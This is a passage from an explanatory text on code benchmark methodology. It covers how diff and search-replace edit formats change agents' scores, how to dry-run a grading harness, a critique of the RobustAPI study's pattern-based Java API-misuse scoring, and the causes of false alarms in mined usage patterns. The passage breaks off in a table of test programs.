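     f.close()
-    return line
+    return line.rstrip("\n")
```

The first line gives the position and length of the passage before and after the change. A minus sign marks a line to remove and a plus sign marks a line to add. If the numbers or the surrounding code are wrong, the software that applies the edit may reject it. A search-replace edit needs no line numbers because the model quotes the old text, `return line`, and gives its replacement.

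Zheng and colleagues show how much the answer format and tools can matter. In their simplest setup, an agent called OpenClaw, running GLM 5.1, wrote its changes as a diff. The diff could not be applied in 69.1% of the tasks, and the score was 19.3%. In the full setup, the agent edited the files with tools and the harness produced the diff from the changed files. Fewer than 1.5% of the diffs then failed to apply, and the same agent and model scored 71.2%.

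The best controlled comparison of formats is from Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues (2025), in *Diff-XYZ*. They took 1,000 edits from real projects in five programming languages and gave the model both the old and the new code. It only had to express the difference in the required format, so a failure says nothing about whether it could have solved the programming problem. The harness applied each edit and checked whether the result matched the new code exactly, apart from blank lines:

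| Model | Unified diff | Search-replace |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 81% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 41% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 23% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 50% | 7% |

Search-replace was better for all the larger models, but a benchmark that used it would have made GPT-4.1-nano look almost incapable of editing code. The models had a single attempt, without tools or extended reasoning, and all of them are now old. The results therefore show that a format can hide ability, but not how much it would lower a current agent's score.

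Unfamiliarity with a format is only part of the problem. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model separately on each format. The model passed 57.1% of tasks when it rewrote the whole program, 54.4% with diffs that located changes by the surrounding code, and 33.2% with ordinary unified diffs.

An edit can also land in the wrong place without causing an error. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) shifted files by one line before applying line-number edits, and 99.1% of these edits silently damaged the file. Exact search-replace edits never did, because they were applied only when the quoted text matched. A count of rejected edits would miss the worst failures of line-number formats.

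Agents can often recover from a rejected edit by trying again. In *CODESTRUCT* (2026), removing a more structured editing tool lowered GPT-5-mini's score by only 1.4 points but raised the cost by 38.7%. Harnesses also differ in how strict they are. The one in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) tries nine ways of matching the quoted text, including ignoring indentation, before rejecting an edit.

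### Is following the format part of the skill?

There is a good case for counting format failures, because programs have to work with other programs. If a payment system requires the date as 2026-12-05, code that produces "5 December" is wrong even if it calculates the right day. Similarly, a company that has chosen an agent harness needs a model that can edit files in it, and has little use for one that works better only in other harnesses.

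The case against requiring a fixed format is that many formats exist only to make the benchmark easier to run. Users of a chat assistant don't care whether the import and the function are in the same code block. A fixed format can also favor models trained on it. Glukhov and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 often wrote OpenAI's own patch format when they asked it for a unified diff without describing the format. Adding a description raised its score from 34% to 76%.

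If the task specifies the layout of the program's output, a layout mistake should count as an error. Mistakes in the packaging around the program should count only if the benchmark claims to measure instruction following or performance in a particular harness. If it claims to measure programming ability, the builder should repair harmless packaging errors by a fixed rule, the same for all models, and publish the scores before and after the repair. The rule must not repair the program itself, because adding a forgotten import, for instance, would give the model credit for something it didn't do.

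Agents can be tested in one common harness or in each developer's own. A common harness gives every model the same tools, but it may suit some models better than others, as Terminus-2 apparently did. Developers' own harnesses show what customers can get, but the scores then compare systems rather than models, as *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, argues. Testing with both, as CAIS did for the GPT-5.4 models, shows how much the conclusion depends on the harness.

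### A dry run from response to grade

Before testing any model, the builder should send answers with known grades through the whole chain. It isn't enough to give the reference solution directly to the tests, because that skips the extractor. For the file-reading task, a dry run might include these responses:

| Response | Expected grade |
|---|---|
| Reference solution in one marked block | Pass |
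| Import and function in separate blocks | Pass |
| Correct function, then a usage example | Pass |
| Correct function with the closing code marker missing | Pass |
| Correct function that calls a helper defined below it | Pass |
| Function that returns the whole file | Fail |
| Empty response | Fail |

A builder who wants to enforce the format would expect some of these passes to count as failures, but should decide that in advance. For an agent benchmark, a script can replace the model and make a known edit with each tool.

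Dan and colleagues checked that the reference solution passed and an empty one failed on all 642 of their tasks. The hand-written variants are still necessary because the harness can fail on other correct solutions even when it handles the reference. An earlier version of the benchmark could not install its hidden tests when an agent had edited the same test data file, and two models lost 44 runs as a result. In another 13 attempts, the grader crashed because an agent had rebuilt part of a project with a different version of Node, the program that runs JavaScript, than the grader used.

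Once real results arrive, someone should read a random sample of each model's failures, starting with those where no test ran. The harness can record how it extracted each answer and where each failure happened: no code found, edit rejected, limit reached, program crashed or test failed.

Results should list extraction failures separately. Suppose a model passes 120 of 164 tasks, fails the tests on 35, and the extractor finds no usable code in the other nine responses. The score is 73.2% if those nine count as failures. Dropping them gives 77.4%, but on a different and perhaps easier set of tasks, since long answers to hard problems are more likely to be cut off. The treatment of unusable answers also changed Llama 2's misuse rate in Zhong and Wang's RobustAPI study. It is safest to recover the code from the nine responses and grade it. Until then, the pass rate of the model's programs could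 be anywhere from 73.2% to 78.7%.

A published score should come with the versions of the model, harness, task set and software environment, as well as the tools, limits and excluded tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page does this well, listing the three tools, a limit of 2 million uncached tokens per task, the reason for using 484 of the 500 tasks, and a dated log of changes. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded the harness, environment and token limits together, and scores rose significantly. It re-evaluated the key models and by default shows only results from the new version, because a chart that mixed the two versions would have made part of the gain from the upgrade look like progress in the models.

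## Scoring code against expected call sequences: the RobustAPI study

A benchmark also needs a rule for grading the answers its harness extracts. Most of the benchmarks discussed so far run tests, but Zhong and Wang grade the Java answers in RobustAPI by usage patterns. They first released the study in 2023 and published it in March 2024, with results for GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2, Vicuna 1.5 and two small versions of DeepSeek-Coder. Those models are long out of date, so the percentages don't show how current models perform. The method is still worth studying in detail because anyone who writes expected call patterns faces the same choices.

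Zhong and Wang's best-known result is that 62% of the code from GPT-4 contained API misuse. Strictly speaking, a library call is misuse only if it breaks a real requirement of the library in the context where the call appears. RobustAPI counts every departure from one of its usage patterns as misuse, so the accuracy of the 62% figure depends on the patterns and how the checker applies them.

### From a Stack Overflow question to a prompt

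RobustAPI consists of 1,208 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask each other for help. Each question concerns one of 18 functions in Java or Android libraries, such as `List.get`, which fetches an item from a list. The topics are very uneven: 404 questions are about data structures, 390 about reading and writing files, and 307 about text processing, but only ten about cryptography. A model could get every cryptography question wrong and its total would barely change. (The paper's chart of results for each function has 23 names, five of which are missing from its table of 18, so it isn't entirely clear which functions the results cover.)

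The prompt template first introduces the task and the required answer format, then gives a demonstration example (in the experiments that use one), the question, and a hint naming the function to use. Zhong and Wang left out the library's documentation to imitate a beginner who asks a model for help without reading it.

The hint makes pattern grading possible, since the checker can only judge a call that the answer contains, but it also changes the task. A model asked to save text might use `Files.writeString`, which opens and closes the file by itself. If the hint names `PrintWriter.write` instead, the model's code has to close the file explicitly, and may fail to do so.

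The benchmark's 41 usage patterns, which the paper calls rules, come from ExampleCheck, an earlier project on API misuse in Stack Overflow answers. Some patterns require a check before a call, such as calling `File.exists()` before `File.createNewFile()`. Others require a second call afterwards, such as `close()` after writing to a file. A third group requires a control structure, usually a try-catch block. If code in the `try` part throws an exception, which is Java's way of signaling an error, Java jumps to the `catch` part, which can handle the error.

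### How the checker compares the calls

The paper demonstrates the checker on an answer that reads a file with `RandomAccessFile`. With some names changed, the code is:

```java
try {
    RandomAccessFile f = new RandomAccessFile("data.json", "r");
    byte[] buffer = new byte[1024];
    int count = f.read(buffer, 0, buffer.length);
} catch (Exception e) {
    e.printStackTrace();
}
```

The checker first works out whether the answer is a complete method or just loose lines, and adds whatever surrounding code it needs to build an abstract syntax tree. From the tree it lists the calls and control structures in order. For each call it infers the type of the object, here `RandomAccessFile`, and uses the type and the function name to look up the pattern. Finally, it finds the longest sequence that the pattern and the answer have in common:

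| Expected pattern | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| start of `try` | start of `try` |
| | `RandomAccessFile()` |
| `read()` | `read()` |
| `close()` | *missing* |
| end of block | end of block |
| start of `catch` | start of `catch` |
| | `printStackTrace()` |
| end of block | end of block |

The answer contains five of the six expected elements in the right order. The comparison can skip the two extra calls, but the checker reports a misuse because `close()` is missing.

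That verdict is reasonable. According to the Java documentation page *Class RandomAccessFile*, `close()` releases the file's system resources, and the answer never releases them.

The version that Zhong and Wang present as correct calls `close()` on the last line of the `try` part, so if `read()` throws an exception, Java jumps to `catch` and leaves the file open. This is the situation the try-catch block is meant to handle. Java programmers can avoid the problem with a `finally` block, which runs whether or not an exception occurs, or with a try-with-resources statement, which closes the file automatically as `with` does in Python. Neither form puts a `close()` call between `read()` and the end of the `try` part, so neither matches the pattern in the table. The paper mentions no alternative patterns for them.

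The explanation for the try-catch requirement is also partly wrong. Zhong and Wang write that `read()` throws an `IndexOutOfBoundsException` if it reaches the buffer limit before it has read the expected bytes. *Class RandomAccessFile* attributes this exception to a request for an impossible part of the buffer, such as one with a negative length. The call above requests exactly the buffer's length, so it can't trigger the exception, and at the end of the file `read()` returns −1. A read error does throw an `IOException`, so the program still needs some way of dealing with exceptions.

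### Questions that people had already got wrong

Zhong and Wang kept a question only if its answer on Stack Overflow contained an API misuse. They wanted answerable questions on which people tend to make mistakes. This is a sensible way to build a difficult benchmark, but the resulting misuse rate doesn't represent the rate for ordinary programming requests.

An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Zhong and Wang cite an earlier study that found misuse in 31% of Stack Overflow code examples, so suppose that 300 of 1,000 ordinary questions have a human answer with a misuse. Suppose also that a model misuses the API on 65% of those 300 questions and on 15% of the other 700. Its misuse rate across all the questions would be 30% (195 plus 105 cases), but a benchmark that kept only the 300 difficult ones would report 65%. The real difference might be larger or smaller, because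 Zhong and Wang didn't test the models on questions with good human answers.

The selection also rules out a comparison between models and people. The human answers in RobustAPI have a misuse rate of 100% by construction, so any model will look good in comparison.

The selection of questions may also have produced more false rejections than a random sample would. The paper does not explain how the researchers established that a human answer contained a misuse. If they used the same patterns that score the models, they would also have collected questions on which a pattern is wrong. Suppose a pattern requires a length check before every `List.get`, and a human answer puts three items in a list and then fetches the first, which is safe without a check. The pattern flags the answer, so the question enters the benchmark, and a model that writes the same safe code is flagged too.

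A benchmark builder who selects tasks by known human errors can deal with this by having someone confirm each error first. Reporting a separate result for a smaller random sample of ordinary questions would show how much the selection raises the rate.

### The 62% and its denominator

Zhong and Wang sort the answers into three groups: those in which the checker finds a departure from a pattern, those in which it finds none, and those with no code or code that doesn't compile. From the sizes of these groups they calculate three rates:

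- The misuse rate is the number of departures divided by the number of compilable answers.
- The compilation rate is the number of compilable answers divided by the number of questions.
- The overall misuse percentage is the number of departures divided by the number of questions.

The third rate is the product of the other two. For GPT-4 without a demonstration example, 90.23% of questions got a compilable answer and 68.81% of those answers contained misuse, so the third rate is 62.09%. This is the share of all questions that GPT-4 answered with compilable code containing misuse, although the abstract describes it as the share of generated code that contains misuse.

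Converting the percentages back to counts makes the results easier to compare:

| Model and prompt | Departs from a pattern | No departure found | No compilable code | Misuse rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5, no example | 602 | 354 | 252 | 62.97% |
| GPT-4, no example | 750 | 340 | 118 | 68.81% |
| Llama 2, no example | 8 | 101 | 1,099 | 7.34% |
| Llama 2, unrelated example | 594 | 374 | 240 | 61.36% |

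Zhong and Wang call it counterintuitive that GPT-4 had a higher misuse rate than GPT-3.5. The counts make this less surprising. The two models answered almost the same number of questions without a detected fault, 354 and 340. GPT-4 produced compilable code for 134 more questions, and the number of departures from the expected call sequences rose by about as much. One possible reason is that the extra questions were harder, and GPT-3.5 wasn't marked for misuse on them because it produced no usable code. Comparing the two models only on questions where both answers compiled would test this.

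The results for Llama 2 are much more extreme. Without an example, it had by far the lowest misuse rate in the study, because it gave compilable code for only 109 of the 1,208 questions. Zhong and Wang warn that most of its answers contained no code. When they added one example of the required answer format, using a library function unrelated to the question, the share of compilable answers rose from 9.02% to 80.13%, and the misuse rate from 7.34% to 61.36%. The number of compilable answers without a detected fault also rose, from 101 to 374, so a reader who saw only the misuse rate would wrongly conclude that the example had made the model about eight times worse.

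The overall misuse percentage does not solve this problem. For Llama 2 without an example it is 0.66%, which looks even better than 7.34%, and a model that never wrote any code would score 0%. None of the three rates measures how often a model gives a good answer, but the share of all questions with a compilable answer and no departure from the expected calls would. That share rises from 8.4% to 31.0% for Llama 2 and is about the same for GPT-3.5 (29.3%) and GPT-4 (28.1%).

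Even this figure can include programs that pass without calling the named function. The checker looks up patterns only for the calls it finds, so a program that ignores the hint has nothing to violate. The paper does not report how many answers called the function. Such passes might partly explain why so few of Llama 2's first 109 programs departed from a pattern, and a builder can easily check by counting answers without the call separately.

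### What createNewFile requires

In the paper's opening illustration, a user asks how to create a file in Java. Llama 2's answer, with shorter names, is:

```java
static void create(String path) {
    File f = new File(path);
    if (!f.exists()) { f.createNewFile(); }
}
```

Zhong and Wang mark Llama 2's answer as correct in syntax and function but unreliable, because it doesn't catch exceptions. They write that the call needs a try-catch block in case the file already exists or its parent folder doesn't. Their correct version calls `createNewFile()` inside such a block, without checking `exists()` first. Yet the same paper gives an `exists()` check before `createNewFile()` as an example of a pattern. Llama 2's answer would satisfy that pattern, while their correct version would violate it.

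The official documentation requires no `exists()` check. According to OpenJDK, the open-source project that develops Java, `createNewFile()` checks whether the file exists and creates it in a single operation. If the file exists, the function returns `false`, so an existing file is not a reason to catch an exception. SEI, a software engineering institute whose secure coding guidance covers Java, adds that the existing contents remain intact. A separate check beforehand is therefore redundant. It is also unreliable, because another program might create the file between the check and the call. A program that needs to know whether the file is new should check the return value, which neither version in the illustration does.

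A missing parent folder causes an `IOException`, but a local try-catch block is only one way to handle it. According to Oracle's Java tutorials, code that might throw such an exception must either catch it or be in a method that declares it, with `throws IOException` in the method's first line. Declaring the exception passes it to the code that called the method, which is often better because that code may be able to deal with the missing folder. The version with a try-catch block prints an error message and carries on, so the rest of the program might assume that the file exists.

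O'Reilly's *Creating a File*, a Java cookbook example, calls `createNewFile()` in a method that declares `throws IOException`, without an `exists()` check or a try-catch block. A checker that required either would reject it.

As printed, Llama 2's answer is faulty because it neither catches nor declares the exception. But Oracle also states that such code does not compile, so the user would get an error message immediately and the code would never reach a running system. The researchers may have cut a `throws` declaration when shortening the answer to fit the illustration. In that case, the code was valid and RobustAPI wrongly rejected it. Either way, the answer is a poor example of code that works but has a hidden reliability problem.

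### What PrintWriter requires

Another example in the paper concerns the function `PrintWriter.write`, which writes text to a file. GPT-3.5 answered the same question under three prompts. With no demonstration example, its answer was essentially this:

```java
PrintWriter out = new PrintWriter("f.txt", true);
out.write("text to append");
out.close();
```

An unrelated example changed little. After an example that used `PrintWriter.write` correctly, the model wrote:

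```java
try {
    String text = "Hello, World!";
    PrintWriter out = new PrintWriter("f.txt", true);
    out.write(text);
} catch (IOException e) { e.printStackTrace(); }
```

Zhong and Wang classify the first two answers as misuse because they don't catch exceptions. They write that in the third, the model had learned to use the API and answered correctly. The third answer has a try-catch block, but it no longer calls `close()`.

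According to OpenJDK's *Class PrintWriter*, the methods of this class, including `write()`, never throw I/O exceptions, but some of the constructors, which open the file, can. If the disk is full, `write()` fails silently, and the program has to call `checkError()` to find out. The try-catch block therefore helps if the file cannot be opened, but not if a write fails.

The missing `close()` is more serious. When writing to a file, `PrintWriter` holds text in memory until the program closes or flushes the writer. Its automatic flushing option applies only to `println`, `printf` and `format`. If the program ends after the third answer, the text may never reach the file. Zhong and Wang's table lists data loss as the consequence of misusing `PrintWriter.write`.

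None of the three answers would compile as printed, because `PrintWriter` has no constructor that takes a file name and a true-or-false value. The original code may have been `new PrintWriter(new FileWriter("f.txt", true))`, where `true` adds new text to the end of the file. The short file name also suggests that someone tidied the code for publication, which may have removed a `close()` call from the third answer. If the constructor were fixed and the enclosing method declared its exceptions, the two rejected answers would write the text and close the file. If the third answer is otherwise complete, the checker rejected two working answers and passed one that could lose data.

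Both illustrations also cast doubt on the word "compilable". Zhong and Wang describe how they parse the code but do not mention running a Java compiler. A parser accepts a call to a constructor that doesn't exist if the syntax is correct. If "compilable" means only that the code parsed, some of the departures in the results are compile errors that any user would notice at once. Benchmark builders can avoid this uncertainty by compiling each answer with the real library before looking for patterns.

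### Safe use or the expected form

Across the whole benchmark, an example with the same library function often had a large effect on the misuse rate:

| Model | No example | Unrelated example | Same function |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.97% | 68.09% | 38.56% |
| GPT-4 | 68.81% | 70.38% | 54.40% |
| Llama 2 | 7.34% | 61.36% | 64.47% |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 45.66% | 57.85% | 42.53% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B base | 41.55% | 75.60% | 64.12% |
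| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B instruct | 47.52% | 59.04% | 38.40% |

The second and third columns are the best comparison because both prompts show the model the answer format. The rate fell from the second column to the third for every model except Llama 2. For GPT-3.5, the number of answers without a detected fault rose from 354 with no example to 599 with a relevant one, so its lower rate was not a side effect of the denominator.

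Zhong and Wang also tried describing the patterns to GPT-3.5 in words instead of showing an example. They had ChatGPT translate the symbolic patterns into ordinary language and added the result to the prompt. The misuse rate was 65.01%, slightly above the 62.97% with no help.

The RobustAPI study concludes that some models can learn to use a function correctly from an example. This interpretation has some merit, because the example solved a different task from the one in the question, so the model had to recognise which parts of the code belonged to the function and carry them over to a new program. Programmers learn from examples in the same way, and an example shows exactly where a check should go, which a sentence may leave unclear.

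The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the models copied the form the checker accepts. Zhong and Wang ran every demonstration example through the checker beforehand to confirm that it matched the patterns. A model that imitated the example's layout would therefore tend to pass, whether or not that layout made its own program safer. If GPT-3.5 had understood the requirement, one might expect a description in words to help at least a little. The `PrintWriter` answer also fits this explanation, since it gained the expected try-catch block but lost the call that saves the data.

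The evidence is inconclusive. Only GPT-3.5 received the patterns in words, and ChatGPT may have translated them badly. The `PrintWriter` case is a single answer that the researchers may have edited. GPT-3.5 was also much worse at following written instructions than current models, so the failure of the verbal patterns may be evidence about that model more than about examples in general.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving the models safe examples in a form that the checker does not expect, such as try-with-resources for closing a file. Java programmers who didn't know which prompt had produced each answer would then judge the code. If the models had learned to use the function safely, the programmers should find fewer faults, even though the checker might report more. Including questions that don't need the pattern would also help. A model that adds a length check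 before fetching an item from a list it has just filled is probably copying the example, whether or not the check is needed.

Until someone runs such an experiment, a benchmark with demonstration examples should include results with and without them. Temperature mattered far less than the example did. With a relevant example, GPT-3.5's misuse rate stayed between 38.56% and 39.77% at the three temperatures Zhong and Wang tried.

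### Code that runs and fails later

Zhong and Wang mainly argue that code can run, give the right result and still be unreliable. Beginners are particularly at risk because they may not recognise the fault in code that seems to work. This argument does not depend on the 62% figure, and the `RandomAccessFile` answer supports it well. The static analysis was also fast, taking less than seven minutes for each model's answers.

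The argument also works for many errors that the Java compiler does not flag. A program that reads the tenth item of a five-item list compiles and then crashes. The argument works less well for exceptions that the compiler requires the programmer to catch or declare, because failing to do so produces a compile error. The paper gives misuse rates for each function but not for each type of pattern, so readers cannot tell how many of GPT-4's 750 departures involved missing `close()` calls or length checks, and how many involved missing try-catch blocks that the program may not have needed.

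Zhong and Wang report no manual check of the checker's verdicts on model answers. They write that using a syntax tree is more accurate than searching for keywords, which is plausible, but they don't report how often a flagged misuse was a real one. The study does show that these models often departed from the expected patterns on questions where people had also gone wrong, and that one example in the prompt could greatly change the rate of these departures.

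A benchmark builder with a similar checker could ask Java programmers to judge random samples of the answers it flagged and the answers it passed, then use the checker's errors to correct the published rate. The questions that a model fails repeatedly also deserve attention. When the prompt included a relevant example, GPT-3.5 passed 46% of the questions at the first attempt and 80% within ten. If all the questions had been equally hard, ten attempts would almost always have included a pass. The failures must cluster on certain questions, so either the model has a persistent weakness there or the expected call pattern doesn't suit the task.

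Later studies of API misuse have put more work into human checking. *An Investigation into Misuse of Java Security APIs by Large Language Models* (2024) first checked whether ChatGPT's code used the intended API, and set aside answers that chose a deprecated one. The researchers then ran the static analyser CryptoGuard, removed its false alarms by hand and searched for faults it had missed. *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models* (2025) used manual annotation to classify the mistakes of StarCoder, Qwen2.5-Coder and GitHub Copilot. Human judges also make mistakes and can grade far fewer answers than a program can, but they can accept a `finally` block or a `throws` declaration that no one has written a pattern for.

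## Checking that a usage pattern applies to the code it judges

RobustAPI's rules come from ExampleCheck, a tool that learns usage patterns from existing programs. Learning them automatically is attractive because Java libraries have thousands of functions, too many for anyone to write all the rules by hand. But the patterns only show what programmers usually do. They don't show whether the library requires it or whether leaving it out would harm a particular program. People have to check both before they grade code with a pattern.

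### How a tool learns a usage pattern

ExampleCheck, described in *Augmenting Stack Overflow with API Usage Patterns Mined from GitHub* (Reinhardt, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), analyzes one library function at a time. It collects code from GitHub that calls the function and removes statements unrelated to the call. It then looks for calls and control structures that often appear together in the same order, and for the conditions that programmers check before making the call.

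Programmers can write the same condition in several ways. *Are Online Code Examples Reliable?*, an earlier, anonymous draft of the ExampleCheck study, gives the example of `substring(start)`, which returns the text from a given position onwards. Some programmers check `start >= 0` and others check `-1 < start`, which is equivalent for whole numbers. ExampleCheck uses a logic solver to find equivalent conditions and counts them together. With the draft's default settings, a condition must appear in at least half of the collected code to become part of a pattern.

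A good practice can be uncommon in real code. The draft recommends calling `PrintWriter.close()` in a `finally` block, so that the program saves its text even if an error interrupts the writing. Only 17% of the GitHub code that calls `close()` does this, and the pattern came 14th in the tool's ranking. It is also possible to mistake a habit that most programmers share for a requirement, because the two look the same.

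In *Are Code Examples on an Online Q&A Forum Reliable?*, Zhang, Upadhyaya and colleagues (2018) mined 380,000 GitHub projects for usage patterns of 100 popular Java functions and found 245. They compared each pattern with online documentation and kept the 180 they could confirm. According to Pereira's (2018) lecture slides on the study, every project had at least 100 revisions and two contributors, so beginners' abandoned experiments are unlikely to explain the 65 rejected patterns.

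### When a confirmed rule raises a false alarm

Zhang and colleagues then checked 217,818 Stack Overflow answers against the 180 confirmed patterns, and the tool flagged about 31% of them. Two of the researchers read 400 flagged answers and found real misuse in 289 (72%), where the code could, for example, crash or leak resources if someone reused it unchanged. The code in the other 111 had also broken a rule supported by the documentation, but the researchers did not confirm a misuse.

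Two examples from the draft, slightly shortened here, show how this can happen. Both look up a value in a `HashMap`, a table of keys and values, without checking that the key exists:

```java
double getRate(int years) {
    return rates.get(years);
}
```

```java
for (String key : replacements.keySet()) {
    String text = replacements.get(key);
}
```

The `rates` table has entries only for 15 and 30 years. For any other number, `get` returns `null`, and converting this to a `double` crashes the program. The loop can't have this problem, because it looks up only keys taken from the same table. A rule that requires a check before `get` therefore needs an applicability condition, which states when breaking the rule is a fault. Here the condition is that the key might be missing and the program couldn't handle `null`.

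In *Should you copypaste code from Stack Overflow?*, Lung summarises the published study and lists several causes of its false alarms. The tool had too little information about what functions guarantee after they run, and it flagged correct but rare usages. It also missed warnings in the text around the code and couldn't connect examples split across several blocks.

The draft reports a different sample with 42 false alarms and explains 39 of them. In 15, comparing sequences of calls was not enough, as with the loop above. In three, the call or check that seemed to be missing was in another method. In the remaining 21, whoever wrote the answer had mentioned the missing check in the text. Language models often add such remarks too, but an extractor that keeps only the code discards them. That is reasonable if the benchmark is meant to measure the code, but not if it is meant to measure how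 well a model advises a programmer.

### What caused 213 false alarms

*A Systematic Evaluation of Static API-Misuse Detectors*, by Amann, Nguyen and colleagues (2017), gives the most detailed analysis of false alarms. The researchers ran four detectors on five Java projects. Each detector mines patterns from a project and then looks for code in the same project that departs from them. Two reviewers independently judged up to 20 of the highest-ranked findings from each run, using the project's code, the library's documentation and, where possible, the library's source code.

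| Detector | Findings reviewed | Confirmed misuses | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tikanga | 44 | 5 | 11.4% |
| Jadet | 39 | 4 | 10.3% |
| DMMC | 81 | 8 | 9.9% |
| GrouMiner | 66 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 230 | 17 | 7.4% |

Precision is the share of findings that are real misuses. Some of the 17 were duplicates, which left 14 different misuses, all of them missing checks before code took an element from a collection. Amann and colleagues sorted the other 213 findings by cause:

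| Cause | False alarms | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| Uncommon but permitted usage | 73 | Reading the key of a map entry but not its value |
| Imprecise analysis of the program | 51 | Overlooking a call in a helper method |
| Alternative correct usage | 41 | Calling `isEmpty()` instead of `hasNext()` |
| Use inside a class | 26 | A class that relies on its callers to make the check |
| Dependent objects | 14 | Checking only one of two lists that always have the same length |
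| Bug in the detector | 5 | A warning that names no missing call |
| Repeatable call | 3 | Calling `append()` once when the pattern has two calls |

Uncommon usage was the largest group. This loop prints the names in a table of ages:

```java
for (Map.Entry<String, Integer> entry : ages.entrySet()) {
    System.out.println(entry.getKey());
}
```

Programs that call `getKey()` usually call `getValue()` as well, so DMMC and Jadet learned the two calls as a pattern. The library doesn't require both, and a program that needs only the keys has no reason to read the values. Forty-two of the false alarms were about getter methods like these, which the code had left out or called in an unusual order.

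Alternative usage is different in that the library does have a requirement, but the code meets it in another way. An iterator hands out the elements of a collection one at a time. Its `next()` method throws an exception if none are left, so programmers usually call `hasNext()` first. They don't need to here:

```java
if (names.isEmpty()) {
    return "nobody";
}
return names.iterator().next();
```

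If the list is empty, the method returns before it reaches `next()`. Otherwise the new iterator has at least one element. Three of the detectors raised 16 false alarms about code that checked `isEmpty()` or `size()` and then took only the first element. Even the two reviewers initially disagreed about several iterators that DMMC had flagged in code that checked the collection's size.

The false alarms about use inside a class are harder to recognise, because the reason why the code is safe lies outside the method that makes the call. The following class, modelled on an example from the paper, joins two iterators into one:

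```java
class Joined implements Iterator<String> {
    Iterator<String> a, b;

    public boolean hasNext() {
        return a.hasNext() || b.hasNext();
    }
    public String next() {
        if (a.hasNext()) return a.next();
        return b.next();
    }
}
```

The code doesn't check `b` before the last call to `next()`, and adding a check would gain nothing. `Joined` is itself an iterator, so code that uses it should call its `hasNext()` first. If that returns true and `a` has run out, `b` must have an element. If the caller forgets and `b` is empty, `b.next()` throws the exception that an iterator is supposed to throw when it has no elements left.

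If a program always adds to two dependent lists together, checking the length of one is enough. Amann and colleagues count warnings about such code as false alarms because it works, but they call the practice dangerous because a later change could easily make the lengths differ. A benchmark of correctness should therefore accept this code, though a benchmark of maintainability might not.

These precision figures don't carry over to a benchmark whose rules people have validated. The four detectors learned their patterns from single projects, which often contain few examples of a function, and nobody compared the patterns with the documentation before the test. Precision also depends on how common faults are in the code. Suppose a checker finds every fault and wrongly flags 5% of correct calls. If half of the calls are faulty, about 95% of its warnings are right, but if only 1% are faulty,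 about 17% are right. Amann and colleagues used established software projects, where faults are probably rarer than in Stack Overflow answers. The causes of the false alarms are more likely to carry over, because models also write helper methods, alternative checks and unusual but permitted calls.

### The same code in another order

Lamothe, Li and Shang (2021), in *Assisting Example-based API Misuse Detection via Complementary Artificial Examples*, studied a newer detector, MuDetect. It can learn from many projects at once, and its precision is 2.5 times that of earlier detectors, according to a review by Sultana (2021), *Investigating Next Steps in Static API-Misuse Detection*. Lamothe and colleagues instead had it learn from each project separately, because combining hundreds of projects would have taken too long. MuDetect reported 206,302 possible misuses in 818 projects, and the researchers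 read a random sample of 384.

The paper's classification of the 384 detections is more cautious than its abstract, which describes them all as false. In 155 cases, the code used the function for a different purpose from the examples MuDetect learned from. Another 108 were alternative correct usages, and 13 were real misuses. The reviewers couldn't settle the remaining 108, so the share of real misuses could be from 3% to 32%.

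Some of the alternatives differ from the expected pattern only in layout. These two statements do the same thing:

```java
if (m.containsKey(k)) { repeats++; } else { m.put(k, v); }

if (!m.containsKey(k)) { m.put(k, v); } else { repeats++; }
```

MuDetect had learned a pattern with `put` in the `else` branch, so it flagged code that reversed the condition. There were 15 cases of this kind and 46 involving chained calls. For example, a program can add two pieces of text in separate statements or chain the calls, as in `sb.append("a").append("b")`.

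Lamothe and colleagues wrote rules for turning one form into another and gave the detector the additional examples. This removed 55 false alarms in 50 other projects. In a separate test on known misuses, the detector found 94.7% of them, the same as before. An older system, *Alattin* by Thummalapenta and Xie (2010), mined alternative patterns from existing code. Neither approach helps much with the 155 cases where the code had a different purpose, because the pattern doesn't apply to them.

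### Writing a record for each rule

A benchmark builder can use these findings to check each rule before it affects a score. The rule "call `hasNext()` before `next()`" is a good one to start with, because it protects against a real crash and has also caused many false alarms. The builder first writes a short record of what the rule is for:

| Question | Answer for `next()` |
|---|---|
| What requirement does the rule protect? | The iterator must have an element left when the program calls `next()`. |
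| Which documentation states it? | The Java documentation of `Iterator.next()`, which lists an exception for the case where no elements remain. |
| When does a breach do harm? | When the collection might be empty or used up, and the program doesn't handle the exception properly. |
| What else satisfies the requirement? | Checking `isEmpty()` or `size()` before taking the first element; having just added an element; a `for` loop over the collection; a guarantee from the caller or the task. |

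Writing the record already shows the problem with the original rule. The requirement is that an element is left, and calling `hasNext()` is only one way to check.

If the documentation doesn't state a requirement, the library's source code may show one. Past bug fixes are also useful evidence, since a programmer who added a missing check presumably had a reason. In a dissertation, Nielebock (2025) found that detecting misuses based on earlier fixes was more precise than using existing detectors. The record should also name the library version, because a later release may change what a function does.

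The harm condition has to take the prompt into account. If the task description specifies that the list contains at least one name, an answer that doesn't check for an empty list is correct. Otherwise, the builder has to decide whether an empty list is a reasonable input. The draft of the ExampleCheck study describes two cases where a breach is harmless: the calling code catches and handles the exception, or the condition that would cause the error never occurs.

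### Testing the rule on short programs

Next, the builder writes programs whose correct verdict is obvious to any Java programmer, and runs the checker on them. Half should be correct code that looks different from the pattern, and half should be faulty code that resembles it. In the table below, `names` is a list that may be empty, `it` is a new iterator over `names`, and `other` is an iterator over another list. The original rule accepts any earlier call to `hasNext()`. The revised rule requires a call to `hasNext()` on the same iterator, or to `isEmpty()`, `size()` or `add()` on that iterator's collection.

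| Program | Correct verdict | Original rule | Revised rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `if (it.hasNext()) return it.next();` | Pass | Pass | Pass |
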